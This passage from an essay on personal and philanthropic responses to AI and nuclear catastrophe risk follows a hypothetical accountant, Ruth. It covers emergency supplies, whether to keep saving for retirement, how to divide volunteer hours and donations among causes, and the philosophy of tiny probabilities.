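That budget looks reasonable on rough numbers. Suppose Ruth spends $400 and 40 hours, with her time valued at $25 an hour. The total is $1,400, or $280 a year if the preparations last five years. At $10 per micromort, they are worth it if they remove 28 micromorts a year, or about 9 for each member of the family. If the chance of a survivable AI disaster is 1 percent a year (an invented figure), the preparations only have to raise each person's chance of surviving it by about 0.1 percentage points. If the chance is 0.1 percent a year, they have to add about 1 point. Most of the cost is Ruth's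 time, so a second week of research would be harder to justify than a second box of supplies.

### Supplies and plans

Ruth's nuclear kit already covers most of what she would need. Norman recommends enough food, water, medicine and batteries for one or two weeks without normal services, and thinks the benefit of storing more is less clear. The British government updated its advice on disruptions to everyday services in October 2026, in the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026). It asks households to be able to manage by themselves for only three days, according to The National's *UK government advises stockpiling water and food* (2026).

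Five days after the advice came out, *Beans, water and radios sell out after UK's stockpile warning* (Carey, 2026) reported a rush to buy supplies. A real emergency would probably empty the shelves faster than calm official advice did, so it makes sense to buy supplies in a quiet month.

For a pandemic, the most useful addition is a reusable respirator, a close-fitting mask with replaceable filters. Norman passes on a recommendation for one with high-grade P100 filters, at roughly £20 to £40. Family members may need different sizes, and each should practise checking the seal, which a beard can break. Stored food would let the family stay at home at the start of an outbreak, but a pandemic can last many months, and respirators would make it safer to go out. They would help much less after a nuclear explosion, because inhaling fallout is not the main danger.

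Protection against cyberattacks and fraud depends more on habits than on equipment. Norman recommends a password manager, a different password for every account, a second login check through an app or hardware key, automatic updates and encrypted disks. With separate passwords, a thief who steals one from a shop's database can't use it to log in to the customer's bank account.

AI also makes it easier to impersonate a relative. The family could agree never to send money or private information in response to an urgent message until they have confirmed it another way. If Ruth got a call from someone who sounded like her daughter, saying she was at a police station and needed $2,000, Ruth would hang up and call her daughter's usual number.

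An offline copy of important documents and photographs would survive an attack that wiped or locked everything connected to the internet. Ruth could unplug a backup drive between uses and print the few records she might need in a power cut, such as prescriptions and recent bank statements. Norman's list leaves out cash, but enough small notes for a week's shopping would help if an attack stopped card payments.

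| Preparation | Nuclear emergency | Pandemic | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks of water, food and medicine | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Battery radio and lights | Useful | Little use | Useful |
| Plan for sheltering from fallout | Useful | No use | No use |
| Respirators | Little use | Useful | No use |
| Separate passwords and a family checking rule | No use | Little use | Useful |
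| Offline and printed records | Useful | Little use | Useful |
| Cash | Useful | Little use | Useful |

The security measures are worth having even if no disaster comes, because ordinary criminals already steal passwords and impersonate relatives.

### Whether savings will still matter

Norman's test gives a different answer for larger decisions, because some of them matter most if life goes on as before. In that case, Ruth would need a pension but not a respirator.

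Some prominent people see little point in saving for retirement, for opposite reasons. Elon Musk said in January that people shouldn't worry about saving for a retirement 10 or 20 years away because "it won't matter" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He expects AI and robots to give everyone whatever they want. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, hasn't paid into his workplace retirement account for about ten years. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). Together, the two views form an argument that saving is pointless whether AI kills everyone or makes everyone rich.

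The argument leaves out at least two other futures. AI might advance slowly or change less than people expect, and Ruth would then retire much as usual. Or AI might become very powerful while money still matters. In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, a guide to living through the arrival of AI that matches people at most intellectual work, Todd (2024) predicts that wages will collapse and advises building up large savings. Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has also said that investment returns could be very high while companies build data centres and robots, and that savings might buy things nobody can buy today, such as a longer life.

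*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) adds a theoretical reason to save. In its model, a household's wealth determines its share of future AI labour, so each household saves more to get a larger share. No household's share grows because they all do this, but a household that didn't save more would end up with a smaller share.

John-Clark Levin, who studies the path to superhuman AI, takes the opposite view. Levin advises people in their thirties or younger to take the family trip to Italy now, because they will usually get more from a dollar today than after 2050. One critic objected that $1,000 invested now might grow to $1 million by 2040. Levin replied that governments would probably limit what capital could buy, and that small investors would benefit only from an oddly precise concentration of power, with the rich strong enough to shut billions of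 people out of the new wealth but too weak to take it from someone who had saved $7,500 by skipping a holiday. This is a good reason not to save in the hope of vast riches, but people would still need a pension if AI develops slowly. Levin also supports keeping an emergency fund and warns against large debts.

Stopping saving altogether is expensive if the forecast is wrong. Suppose Ruth saves nothing for ten years instead of $3,000 a year, and savings grow 5 percent a year after inflation. If the world is still fairly normal when she turns 65, she will have about $86,000 less. To catch up between 48 and 65, she would have to save about $6,350 a year instead of $3,000.

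During the Cold War, employees of RAND, a research organisation that worked on American nuclear strategy, famously didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, tells this story in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* and thinks their fear may have been reasonable, given how close the world came to nuclear war. But the war didn't happen, and the employees who hadn't saved still needed money for retirement.

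Ruth could save less without stopping. Suppose she has N years of work left and expects M years of retirement, and that each doubling of a year's spending improves her life by the same amount. Let p be the chance that she will need her savings. If we ignore interest and state pensions, she does best by planning to spend p times as much in each year of retirement as in each year of work, which gives:

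saving ÷ normal saving = p × (N + M) ÷ (N + p × M)

With 27 years of work and 20 of retirement, a 40 percent chance of needing the money means saving 54 percent of the normal amount, and a 20 percent chance means saving 30 percent. One online post proposes the simpler rule of multiplying normal saving by the chance that AI will not have transformed the world before retirement, though its author's calculations pointed to saving somewhat more. Todd says a standard economic model justifies spending only 1 or 2 percent more than usual, even with a fairly large allowance for money becoming useless. The answers differ widely because their assumptions do, but all of them support saving something.

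The same reasoning appears in the online discussion *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026). One commenter pointed out that someone who sees an 80 percent chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20 percent, because in that case their whole life is ahead of them.

Saving also leaves Ruth free to change her mind, since she could still spend the money if the outlook became much worse. Mowshowitz notes that Americans can empty a retirement account early in about a week, for a 10 percent penalty plus tax, and that the tax advantages outweigh the penalty after some years.

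Many people need emergency savings more urgently than a pension. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55 percent of American adults had enough set aside for three months of expenses. Such a fund would help after a redundancy, a cyberattack or a broken boiler, so it is worth building however AI develops. Ruth's $40,000 is probably enough to cover her expenses for three months.

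### Work, home and children

Ruth can sort the rest of the advice by asking whether she could undo a decision, and whether she would still be glad she made it if AI turned out well or arrived slowly.

| Decision | Can Ruth undo it? | If AI turns out well | If AI is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep paying into a pension | Mostly, at a cost | May be unnecessary | Valuable |
| Learn skills that AI lacks | Yes | May be unnecessary | Valuable |
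| See elderly relatives more | Yes | Valuable | Valuable |
| Take one big trip now | No, but the cost is limited | Enjoyable, though cheaper later | Fine if affordable |
| Take a sabbatical of several years | Partly | Little lost | Expensive |
| Give up work for good | With difficulty | Little lost | Very expensive |
| Move out of the city | For perhaps $30,000 | Depends on the family's tastes | Depends on the family's tastes |
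| Put off having a child | Perhaps not | Medicine may make up for the delay | Possibly a permanent loss |

Much of Levin's list is sensible at any speed of AI progress. Besides offline backups, Levin recommends close friendships, less social media, good character and time with elderly relatives, who may not live to benefit from new medicine. Levin also warns against motorcycles and drunk driving, because young people may have far more years to lose than they think.

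The most drastic advice comes from an online post whose author puts the chance of a sudden AI takeoff in the coming decades at more than 5 percent. The author imagines being diagnosed with terminal cancer, and says they would quit their job at once, spend more on experiences and perhaps sell the house. But a terminal diagnosis makes an early death nearly certain, while a 5 percent chance of takeoff leaves a 95 percent chance of having to live with the consequences of those choices. The author sees this problem and considers milder options, such as taking a sabbatical of one to five years, or keeping the house and job but saving less for retirement. Mowshowitz says living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a day or a month but soon feels empty, though he would still fulfill a few long-held wishes sooner.

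#### Work

Fear of losing a job to AI is a better reason to save money than to resign. Cameron's *Why Gen Z's wealth-building future could be threatened by AI* reports on a survey by the financial company TIAA in which 40 percent of respondents, and 51 percent of those in Generation Z, saw AI at work as a threat to their retirement plans.

Automation does not always reduce pay at first. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Todd pointed out that American radiologists still earn about $500,000 a year, because they spend only about a third of their time on the image analysis that AI does well. Cash machines halved the number of staff each bank branch needed, but banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose for 20 years until customers began banking on their phones. Todd expects many jobs to go through a similar rise and fall.

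He doesn't think a student who could become a consultant should train as a plumber instead, because the gap in pay is still large and may take a long time to close. The same reasoning favours Ruth staying in accounting but moving towards work that AI does badly, such as settling disputes with suppliers or deciding whether an AI system's figures make sense. If AI progresses slowly, those skills should still help her career.

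#### Where to live

Todd's guide suggests a safe home outside the city and citizenship of a country likely to share in the wealth from AI, such as the United States. Ruth already lives there, so only the first suggestion would require a move. On the earlier figures, protection against nuclear war did not justify the cost of moving. Moving would also help in a pandemic or riots, but nobody has estimated how much. Todd moved to the countryside early in the COVID-19 pandemic and found that it made the following year much more pleasant. Ruth could get some of the same benefit by arranging to stay with a relative in an emergency.

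Todd also sees advantages in long-term debt at a fixed interest rate. Except for mortgages, Mowshowitz advises against borrowing in the hope of never having to repay. A borrower whose loan is due in 2033 will still have to repay it if the world survives until then.

#### Having children

Levin tells people not to rush into having children, because he expects that by the 2030s medicine will make pregnancy in one's forties about as routine as it is now in one's thirties. Todd also leans towards waiting, but only for people who don't much mind whether they start a family now or in five years. Mowshowitz opposes waiting in almost all cases, because he thinks children's lives are worth living even if the world then ends. Norman agrees with much of Levin's list but objects most to this item. He still wants to think more about the question before having children himself.

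Neither having a child nor waiting too long to have one can be reversed, so a forecast about AI is a poor basis for either decision. If Ruth wanted a second child and waited five years, she would be 43 and relying on fertility treatments that don't yet exist. Those treatments would be least likely to arrive if AI progress were slow, which is also when she would have the most years to regret waiting.

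## Dividing effort between several aims

Ruth's five hours a week come to about 2,000 hours over eight years, or roughly one year of full-time work. She could put all of it into AI risk, nuclear risk or her own household, or divide it among them. A division is Pareto-optimal if no other division would serve one of her aims better without serving another worse. Many divisions can meet that condition, so it leaves most of her choice open, although people in her position often use the term to mean the one division that serves all their aims as well as possible.

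### What "Pareto-optimal" means

One plan dominates another if it does at least as well on every aim and better on at least one. A Pareto-optimal allocation is a plan that no other available plan dominates. If f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on measure how well plan x serves each aim, then x is Pareto-optimal when no available plan y meets both of these conditions:

fᵢ(y) ≥ fᵢ(x) for every aim i

fᵢ(y) > fᵢ(x) for at least one aim i

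Ruth can ask whether she could do better on one aim without doing worse on any other. If so, her plan wastes effort; otherwise it is Pareto-optimal, even if it looks lopsided.

The 80/20 rule, or Pareto principle, is a separate idea named after the same Italian economist, Vilfredo Pareto. It is a rule of thumb that about 80 percent of results often come from 20 percent of causes. For example, a shop might earn most of its money from a fifth of its customers. The rule can help Ruth decide where to start, such as with the few supplies that would protect her family most. But it isn't always true, and it doesn't give her a way to compare complete plans.

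### Five plans for 2,000 hours

The scores below are invented. Under their assumptions, 2,000 hours of AI work would earn 100 points for reducing public risk, and an hour of nuclear work would do 60 percent as much as an hour of AI work. Forty hours of preparation would raise each family member's chance of surviving a nuclear catastrophe by 8 percentage points, and 2,000 hours would raise it by 10.

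| Plan | Public risk reduction | Own survival | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI work only | 100 | 0 | No |
| 1,960 hours of AI work, 40 hours at home | 98 | 8 | No |
| 1,000 hours of AI work, 1,000 of nuclear work | 80 | 0 | Yes, by both plans above |
| Home preparation only | 0 | 10 | No |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Yes, by every other plan |

Removing the dominated plans leaves three, including one in which Ruth spends eight years on her basement and does nothing for anyone else. To choose among them, she has to decide how many points of public risk reduction she would give up for one point of survival.

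She doesn't need to know exactly how much she values a survival point. Compared with AI work alone, spending 40 hours on home preparation loses 2 public points and gains 8 survival points, so it is better if she values a survival point at more than 0.25 public points. Compared with home preparation alone, it gains 98 public points and loses 2 survival points, so it is better if she values a survival point at less than 49 public points. The 40-hour plan is therefore the best of the three for anyone whose value lies between 0.25 and 49.

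The list of aims also affects which plans are dominated. If Ruth counts ease as a third aim and measures it in hours left free, doing nothing scores 2,000 and the other plans score zero. Doing nothing is then Pareto-optimal, because no other plan leaves her as much free time. That is a very weak defence, since someone who wanted only free time could say the same about ignoring any problem. The even split between AI and nuclear work is still dominated, because it leaves no more free time than AI work alone.

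If Ruth counted AI risk and nuclear risk as separate aims, the even split would be Pareto-optimal. But so would every other way of dividing 2,000 hours between them, because moving an hour from one to the other always helps one aim and hurts the other.

If Ruth worries about AI and nuclear weapons for the same reason, such as the number of people they could kill, it makes more sense to treat work on them as two means to one end. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity?* lists caring about several issues among the bad reasons for splitting donations, because at any given time one of them will be the most pressing. That argument is persuasive when the issues serve a common purpose, but less so for her daughter's safety and the far future, which Ruth may care about for quite different reasons.

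### Where the next hour does most good

With a single aim, Ruth can do better than remove waste. Let A(h) be the good she does with h hours of AI work, and N(2,000 − h) the good she does by spending the rest on nuclear work. Moving one more hour from nuclear to AI work changes the total by about:

A′(h) − N′(2,000 − h)

Here A′ and N′ are the marginal values of an hour in AI work and nuclear work. If A′ is larger, she should move an hour to AI work, and if N′ is larger, she should move one the other way. She should repeat this until the two values are equal or she has no hours left to move. She should therefore split her effort only if her own work would make the marginal values equal, and otherwise put it all into the field where its marginal value is higher.

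One person's work can hardly ever do that. Suppose people have already put 10,000 person-years into one field and 3,000 into the other, and returns are logarithmic, so that the value of the next year is inversely proportional to the total so far. A 40-year career changes the marginal value as follows:

larger field: 10,000 ÷ 10,040 = 0.996, a fall of 0.4%

smaller field: 3,000 ÷ 3,040 = 0.987, a fall of 1.3%

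A person who started in the better field would have reason to switch before retiring only if the other field's value had been within about 1 percent at the start. Nobody can estimate the value of AI or nuclear work anywhere near that precisely. Ruth's 2,000 hours would lower the marginal value of work by only 0.01 percent in the larger field or 0.03 percent in the smaller one. She should therefore usually pick one field and stay with it until her estimates change.

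Economists and philosophers have long made this argument about donations. Landsburg (1997), in *Giving your all*, imagines someone who plans to give first to CARE, an aid charity, and then to the American Cancer Society. If the donor learned that a stranger had also given to CARE, they would still give to CARE first. Their own first gift reduces the need for aid no more than the stranger's did, so it is no reason to send the second gift elsewhere.

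*The one charity theorem* puts the argument into mathematics. If a donor's gifts x₁, x₂ and so on are small, their total value is very close to a straight-line approximation:

value ≈ value with no gifts + (m₁ × x₁) + (m₂ × x₂) + …

A donor achieves the most total value by giving all the money to the charity where giving has the highest marginal value. An exact tie is very unlikely. Even if the donor is unsure of every charity's marginal value, their best estimates will almost always rank one charity first. The same argument applies to time.

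A large funder is in a different position because its spending uses up the best opportunities. Suppose a funder can pay for 20,000 more person-years, and each doubling of work is equally valuable in both fields. At first, the next year of work is 3.3 times as valuable in the smaller field as in the larger one. The funder should put 7,000 person-years into the smaller field, which brings both fields to 10,000, and divide the other 13,000 equally. By contrast, if Ruth spent a 40-year career in the smaller field, the next year of work there would still be about 3.3 times as valuable.

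In AI safety, Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much as almost any other funder, according to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*. So its decisions can change which projects are worth funding next, and Ruth has to treat the result as fixed.

### When even a small gift should be split

The argument for choosing one field doesn't always extend to choosing one organisation within it. Kuhn points out in *How many causes should you give to?* that most charities are large enough for the ten-thousandth dollar to do about as much good as the first, but some groups have only two or three staff. Keeping such a group's accounts might take Ruth three hours a week, and a fourth hour would achieve very little, so she could spend the remaining two hours on another group's accounts.

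A threshold can also justify a split. If a project needs exactly $2,000 more to start, Ruth could give it that much and send the other $1,000 elsewhere. This works only if she knows how much other people will give. Otherwise each dollar slightly raises the chance that the project reaches its target, and the threshold no longer gives her a reason to split.

A more common worry is that everyone might reason in the same way. If a thousand people with $3,000 each chose the same small group at once, they would send it $3 million when it might need only $500,000. EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* gives this as a reason for donors to coordinate. But donors rarely all give at the same time. Once a group has enough money, the next donor can give to the next-best group, so many people who each support one cause will together support several. Ruth can reduce the risk of giving a group more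 than it needs by asking how much more it could use this year.

### A little preparation first

Household preparation has steeply diminishing returns, because a few quick steps provide most of the protection. In the table of plans, the first 40 hours gained 8 survival points and the next 1,960 gained only 2. A simple curve fits those figures if every 17 hours of work halves the remaining gain. The first 17 hours would add 5 points, the next 17 would add 2.5, and so on towards a limit of 10.

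Ruth should stop when the next hour at home is worth less to her than an hour of AI work, which adds 0.05 public points. How soon that happens depends on how she weighs the two aims.

| Value of a survival point, in public points | Best number of hours at home |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 17 |
| 1 | 51 |
| 10 | 108 |

Someone who cares 40 times as much about their family's survival as another person does should spend only about six times as many hours on it, which is still little more than 5 percent of the total hours. Two people with very different values could therefore agree that Ruth should start with a week or two of preparation and spend nearly all the remaining time on public work. The curve is invented, but the answer should be similar wherever a few early steps provide most of the benefit.

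The order also matters, because a nuclear war could happen in the first year and stored water protects the family from the day Ruth fills the containers. If she left the 40 hours until the end of the eight years, she would do the same work for far less protection.

### How the risks multiply

Humanity has to survive both dangers to have a long future. If a is the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, n is the chance of one from nuclear war, and the two are independent, the chance of avoiding both is:

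(1 − a)(1 − n)

With a at 10 percent and n at 1 percent, that comes to 0.90 × 0.99, or 89.1 percent. The benefit of lowering a risk by one percentage point then depends on which risk it is:

AI risk cut to 9%: 0.91 × 0.99 = 90.09%, a gain of 0.99 points

Nuclear risk cut to 0%: 0.90 × 1.00 = 90%, a gain of 0.90 points

Reducing the AI risk by one percentage point is worth 10 percent more than reducing the nuclear risk by the same amount. The chance that AI destroys the future anyway reduces the value of nuclear work by 10 percent, as in the earlier discussion of short timelines, while the chance of a nuclear catastrophe reduces the value of AI work by only 1 percent.

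The effect grows with the size of the larger risk. If the AI risk were 50 percent, removing a point of it would gain 0.99 points, but removing the point of nuclear risk would gain only 0.50. Vasco Grilo, whose estimate of nuclear extinction risk appeared earlier, discussed this online with the philosopher Adam Elga. Grilo pointed out that adding up the reductions gives nearly the right answer when every risk is 10 percent or less, and Elga agreed that the difference is then modest. For Ruth, a 10 percent correction is tiny compared with the differences between cost-effectiveness estimates, which vary by factors of hundreds.

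Multiplication fits existential catastrophes because any one of them would destroy everything. The harm from catastrophes that humanity survives is mostly additive, since a second one would still kill people who had lived through the first.

The value of surviving this century also depends on later dangers. In the talk *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck (2024) explains that a high background risk makes preventing any one catastrophe less valuable, because another may soon follow. If humanity had a 50 percent chance of ending in each later century, it would survive one more full century on average, compared with 99 if the chance were 1 percent.

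Arvo Muñoz Morán, a colleague of Clatterbuck's, modelled how the value of the future depends on these assumptions. If risk fell sharply after the present period and the value of each period grew with the cube of time, the future was worth 110 million times as much as if both stayed constant. This factor applies to AI and nuclear work alike, so it doesn't help Ruth choose between them, but it matters much more when she compares either with helping people alive now.

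### How people divide money among risks

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested how well people divide money between several risks. They asked Americans to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to spend on preventing three independent disasters. Participants saw how likely each disaster was and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that chance. They had to divide the money to maximise the chance of avoiding all three, which is the product of the chances of avoiding each one.

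The problem had 120 versions, and each participant solved six. In the first experiment, 783 people finished and passed an attention check. The second had two groups, of 797 and 492 people, bringing the total across both experiments to 2,072.

The best answer depends on a ratio for each risk:

current chance of surviving the risk ÷ increase in that chance if the whole budget went to it

Each risk's ratio is the current chance of avoiding it divided by how much the whole budget would raise that chance. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio. With two risks, the budget should be split only if their ratios differ by less than one. Suppose the whole budget could cut AI risk from 10 to 8 percent or nuclear risk from 1 to 0.5 percent. The ratios are 0.90 ÷ 0.02 = 45 for AI and 0.99 ÷ 0.005 = 198 for nuclear war, so all the money should go to AI. Dividing it evenly would raise the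 chance of avoiding both catastrophes by only about 61 percent as much.

On average, participants spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero if all the money goes to one risk and about 1.10 if each risk gets a third. The best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' allocations averaged 1.03. The statistical test suggests that entropy was calculated from the average allocation for each problem. If so, the measure may exaggerate the mistake. If half the participants put everything into one risk and half put everything into another, their average would look like an even split between the two.

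Participants also gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. They responded about 80 percent as strongly as they should have to how much good the money could do, but only about 27 percent as strongly to the current chance of survival.

The second experiment used the same problems but showed both groups the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. One group also saw the number by which the full budget would multiply that chance, so most of the arithmetic was already done. Neither change improved the allocations, and 59 percent of the people who saw the multiplier failed the attention check, compared with about 34 percent in the other group.

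Many of the imaginary disasters were far more likely than real ones. In one problem, the three risks were 98, 91 and 57 percent, which left humanity a 0.08 percent chance of avoiding all of them. With risks that high, it is better to raise one chance of survival from 4 to 9 percent than another from 40 to 80 percent, since 9% × 40% is more than 4% × 80%. Ruth's risks are much smaller, so she would lose little by failing to multiply the chances of survival. She could lose more by spreading her effort evenly, because with small risks and steady returns the best plan is usually to concentrate on one. The experiment used members of the public and assumed steady returns, so it is weaker evidence about how a foundation's staff would divide a large budget.

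*The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) reports nine earlier experiments, with 3,653 participants in all, that found what looks like the opposite mistake. People played lotteries that paid a bonus only if two independent events both happened. In one example, the events had chances of 20 and 40 percent, and a participant could raise one of those chances by typing "ab" 45 times. The overall chance would rise from 8 to 10 percent whether the participant raised the first chance to 25 percent or the second to 50 percent.

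In the first study, which had 252 participants after exclusions, people agreed to do the typing 59 percent of the time when it improved the chance of the less likely event, and 49 percent of the time when it improved the chance of the likelier one. In the second study, participants still favoured the less likely event even when improving the likelier one would have raised their chance of a bonus more. The bias persisted when Lewis and colleagues showed people the overall chance of winning, and it also appeared among managers who read about a business problem described without numbers.

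The two papers tested different decisions. People dividing a budget among three dangers may lean towards equal shares, while people deciding whether to fix one weak point may give too much weight to how weak it is. Ruth could make either mistake, by splitting her hours because that feels fair or by overrating an AI project because AI frightens her most.

Elga and colleagues suggest comparing complete allocations, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk, instead of judging projects one at a time. Ruth can do this with a table like the one for her five plans. This may not remove the bias entirely, since some of Lewis's participants remained biased even when they were shown the overall chances.

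### Reasons to split or choose the lower-ranked cause

Even if AI work ranks first for the average person, Ruth could have good reasons to spend at least some of her time on something else.

#### Personal fit

Personal fit is how well a person would do a particular job compared with other people who might do it. If an average hour of AI work does twice as much good as an average hour of nuclear work, but Ruth would achieve three times as much in nuclear work as in AI work, she should choose nuclear work. She might, for example, know enough about water companies to help plan emergency supplies for after a nuclear war. Bookkeeping is much the same in either field, so fit gives her little reason to prefer doing the accounts for one group over another.

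Fit is a reason to choose one cause over another, but it seldom justifies dividing the same kind of work between them. It doesn't apply to money, since $3,000 from an accountant buys as much as $3,000 from a physicist. Ruth could therefore give all her time to one field and all her money to the other. This is consistent with the rule for one aim, because an extra hour and an extra dollar can do the most good in different fields.

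#### Moral uncertainty

Ruth may not know how much future people should count. By the superforecasters' estimates, nuclear war is the larger risk if only people alive now matter, and AI is the larger risk if all future people together count for as much as a trillion present lives. Suppose she finds the two views equally plausible, and an hour of work removes the same share of either risk. The table uses the expected losses calculated earlier to show how much each plan would achieve under each view, as a share of the most she could achieve under that view.

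| Plan | Only present people count | Future people count for a trillion lives |
|---|---|---|
| All AI work | 77% | 100% |
| All nuclear work | 100% | 21% |
| Even split | 89% | 61% |
| 78% AI, 22% nuclear | 82% | 82% |

If she averages the two columns, AI work alone comes first. She would have to be at least 78 percent confident that only present people count for nuclear work to rank higher. The even split is a poor compromise because its worst result is lower than that of AI work alone. A split of 78 to 22 is best for someone who wants to do equally well on both views, but it improves the worst result by only about five points.

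Coefficient Giving's *Worldview diversification* defends splitting partly because some moral views may not be comparable on a single scale. The organisation gives more money to the views it finds more credible, and accepts that it won't do the most good by any single standard. It also argues that each view offers only a limited number of excellent projects. This second argument is strong for a funder with a billion dollars to give, but Ruth can't exhaust the good projects with $3,000.

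The first argument could apply to Ruth, but anyone who splits money between views is probably giving some of it to one that is badly wrong. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, acknowledged that with perfect information some views would probably turn out to be much better guides to giving than others. Many people who disagree about ethics already fund different causes, so Ruth doesn't have to represent every view herself.

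#### Fear of achieving nothing

Investors spread their money because a gain in one company can make up for a loss in another, but preventing a nuclear war can't make up for human extinction caused by AI. Splitting $3,000 between the two fields also does almost nothing to raise Ruth's chance of making a difference. If that sum has about a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe in either field, it will almost certainly prevent none, however she divides it.

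Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, also raises an ethical objection to risk aversion when choosing for others. He argues that people may be cautious with their own welfare but should do the most expected good when others' welfare is at stake. He thinks the best reasons for splitting apply mainly to large grant-making institutions. Clatterbuck's team, however, considers some forms of risk aversion reasonable, and found that some of these strengthen the case for reducing existential risk while others favour global health.

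The chance of doing harm deserves more attention than the chance of doing nothing. In one scenario that Clatterbuck describes, a project has a 20 percent chance of having any effect, and a 55 percent chance that the effect is good if there is one. If a bad effect would be as large as a good one, the expected benefit is:

20% × (55% − 45%) = 2% of the benefit of success

If a bad effect would be only half as large, the expected benefit more than triples, to 6.5 percent. A project with a slightly smaller benefit but much less potential for harm can therefore be the better choice. Before choosing, Ruth could ask each group how its work might backfire.

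#### Learning

Trying both kinds of work could show Ruth that her first ranking was wrong. Suppose an hour of AI work is worth 1 unit, and she spends her first 100 hours testing nuclear work. Even if those hours achieved nothing else, they would cost her 100 units. If there is a 20 percent chance that she discovers nuclear work is worth 1.5 units an hour to her, the expected gain over the other 1,900 hours is:

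20% × 0.5 × 1,900 = 190 units

The test is worthwhile, but it would not be if the chance of a discovery were 10 percent, because the gain would be only 95 units. Once Ruth has the answer, she no longer needs to split in order to learn. She can also get some information free, for example by reading a group's reports or talking to its staff.

#### Motivation

Someone who works on a single problem for years may lose motivation, and splitting their effort can then achieve more. Suppose Ruth would give up after 1,200 hours if she did only AI work, but would complete all 2,000 if she spent a fifth of them on nuclear work she enjoyed. If an hour of nuclear work is worth half as much as an hour of AI work, the mixed plan is worth 1,600 + 200 = 1,800 hours of AI work, compared with 1,200 for AI work alone.

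Motivation is also an easy excuse for doing whatever is most pleasant, so Ruth should check whether the variety keeps her working. She could record her hours for three months with the nuclear work and three months without it. If the totals are about the same, she can drop the nuclear work without working less. The motivation argument for splitting is even weaker for donations, because a monthly payment to one charity takes no more willpower than payments to two.

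## The case for and against doing nothing

Doing nothing is the easiest plan to keep up, and most people follow it. It can count as Pareto-optimal for someone who values free time, but there are stronger arguments for it. For Ruth, doing nothing could mean not preparing her household, not helping to prevent a catastrophe, or no longer paying attention to the subject. A good reason for one of these may not justify the others.

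### Not preparing and not paying attention

Emergency supplies will probably go unused, which is the usual reason for not preparing, but the same is true of a fire extinguisher. By the earlier estimates, water and a radio cost Ruth's family about $50 a year and choosing a place to shelter is free, so she loses very little if the danger turns out to have been negligible. The case for not preparing is much stronger for an expensive shelter, or for someone who lives so close to a target that no supplies could help.

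The case for not paying attention is better, because worry takes time and protects nobody by itself. Half an hour of alarming news a day is about 180 hours a year, nearly three-quarters of the 250 hours Ruth could spend volunteering. Dread can also lead to bad decisions, such as emptying a pension. But someone who ignores the subject completely won't notice when the facts change.

Ruth only needs to know things that could change what she does. She could spend two evenings a year reviewing her supplies, the groups she supports and her list of events that would make her leave the city. Emergency alerts on her phone would warn her of sudden dangers. If the subject kept her from sleeping or working, she could leave even this twice-yearly review to her husband.

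Neither argument excuses her from helping with prevention. She could give $3,000 a year and rarely read the news.

### One person's effect is tiny

Ruth cannot order a missile off alert or inspect an AI laboratory. Her $3,000 is less than two-millionths of what funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The outcome will almost certainly be the same whatever she does.

However, a tiny chance of affecting billions of people can still be worth a donation. The philosopher Petra Kosonen thinks that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the chance of human extinction by at least 1 in 100,000, according to *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, an online summary of her argument. She considers this a conservative estimate. If every dollar does the same amount of good, Ruth's gift achieves:

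$3,000 ÷ $1 billion × 1/100,000 = 3 in 100 billion

3 in 100 billion × 8 billion people = 0.24 lives

That is $12,500 per life, about 90 times Impact List's price, and it doesn't count anyone born later. Even so, at the $10 million per life used earlier, about a quarter of a life is worth $2.4 million, a very good return on $3,000.

The calculation doesn't show that Ruth should choose AI work. People commonly estimate that charities handing out mosquito nets save a life for around $5,000. On Kosonen's cautious figure, nets would save more than twice as many people now alive for the same money. Someone who does nothing about catastrophes because they give to a malaria charity therefore has a reasonable defence, but it doesn't cover spending the money on a better car.

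### When tiny chances lead to absurd demands

Multiplying small chances by large numbers can also justify foolish choices. Suppose a stranger asks for Ruth's wallet and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion lives. If she thinks he has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being able to do it, handing over the wallet saves 1,000 lives in expectation. If she still refuses, he can promise to save even more lives.

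Ruth could reply that larger promises are less likely to be true, so the probability may fall faster than the promise grows. She would also have a better chance of saving lives by giving the money to a group with a good record. These replies answer the stranger but leave the general problem unsolved. Philosophers call one answer to it fanaticism. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines this as the view that however good an outcome is, a minute chance of something vastly better can be worth more, and however bad an outcome is, a minute chance of a far greater disaster can be worse.

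*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why fanaticism is hard to avoid. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9 percent chance of giving 10 years. That seems a good trade, and so does the next, for 100 years at a probability only 0.1 percent lower. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

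Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of valuing such gambles must have at least one of three unwelcome features:

- It is reckless, meaning that it recommends giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one.
- It is timid, meaning that it sometimes permits refusing an enormously larger prize to avoid a minute drop in the chance of winning.
- It allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

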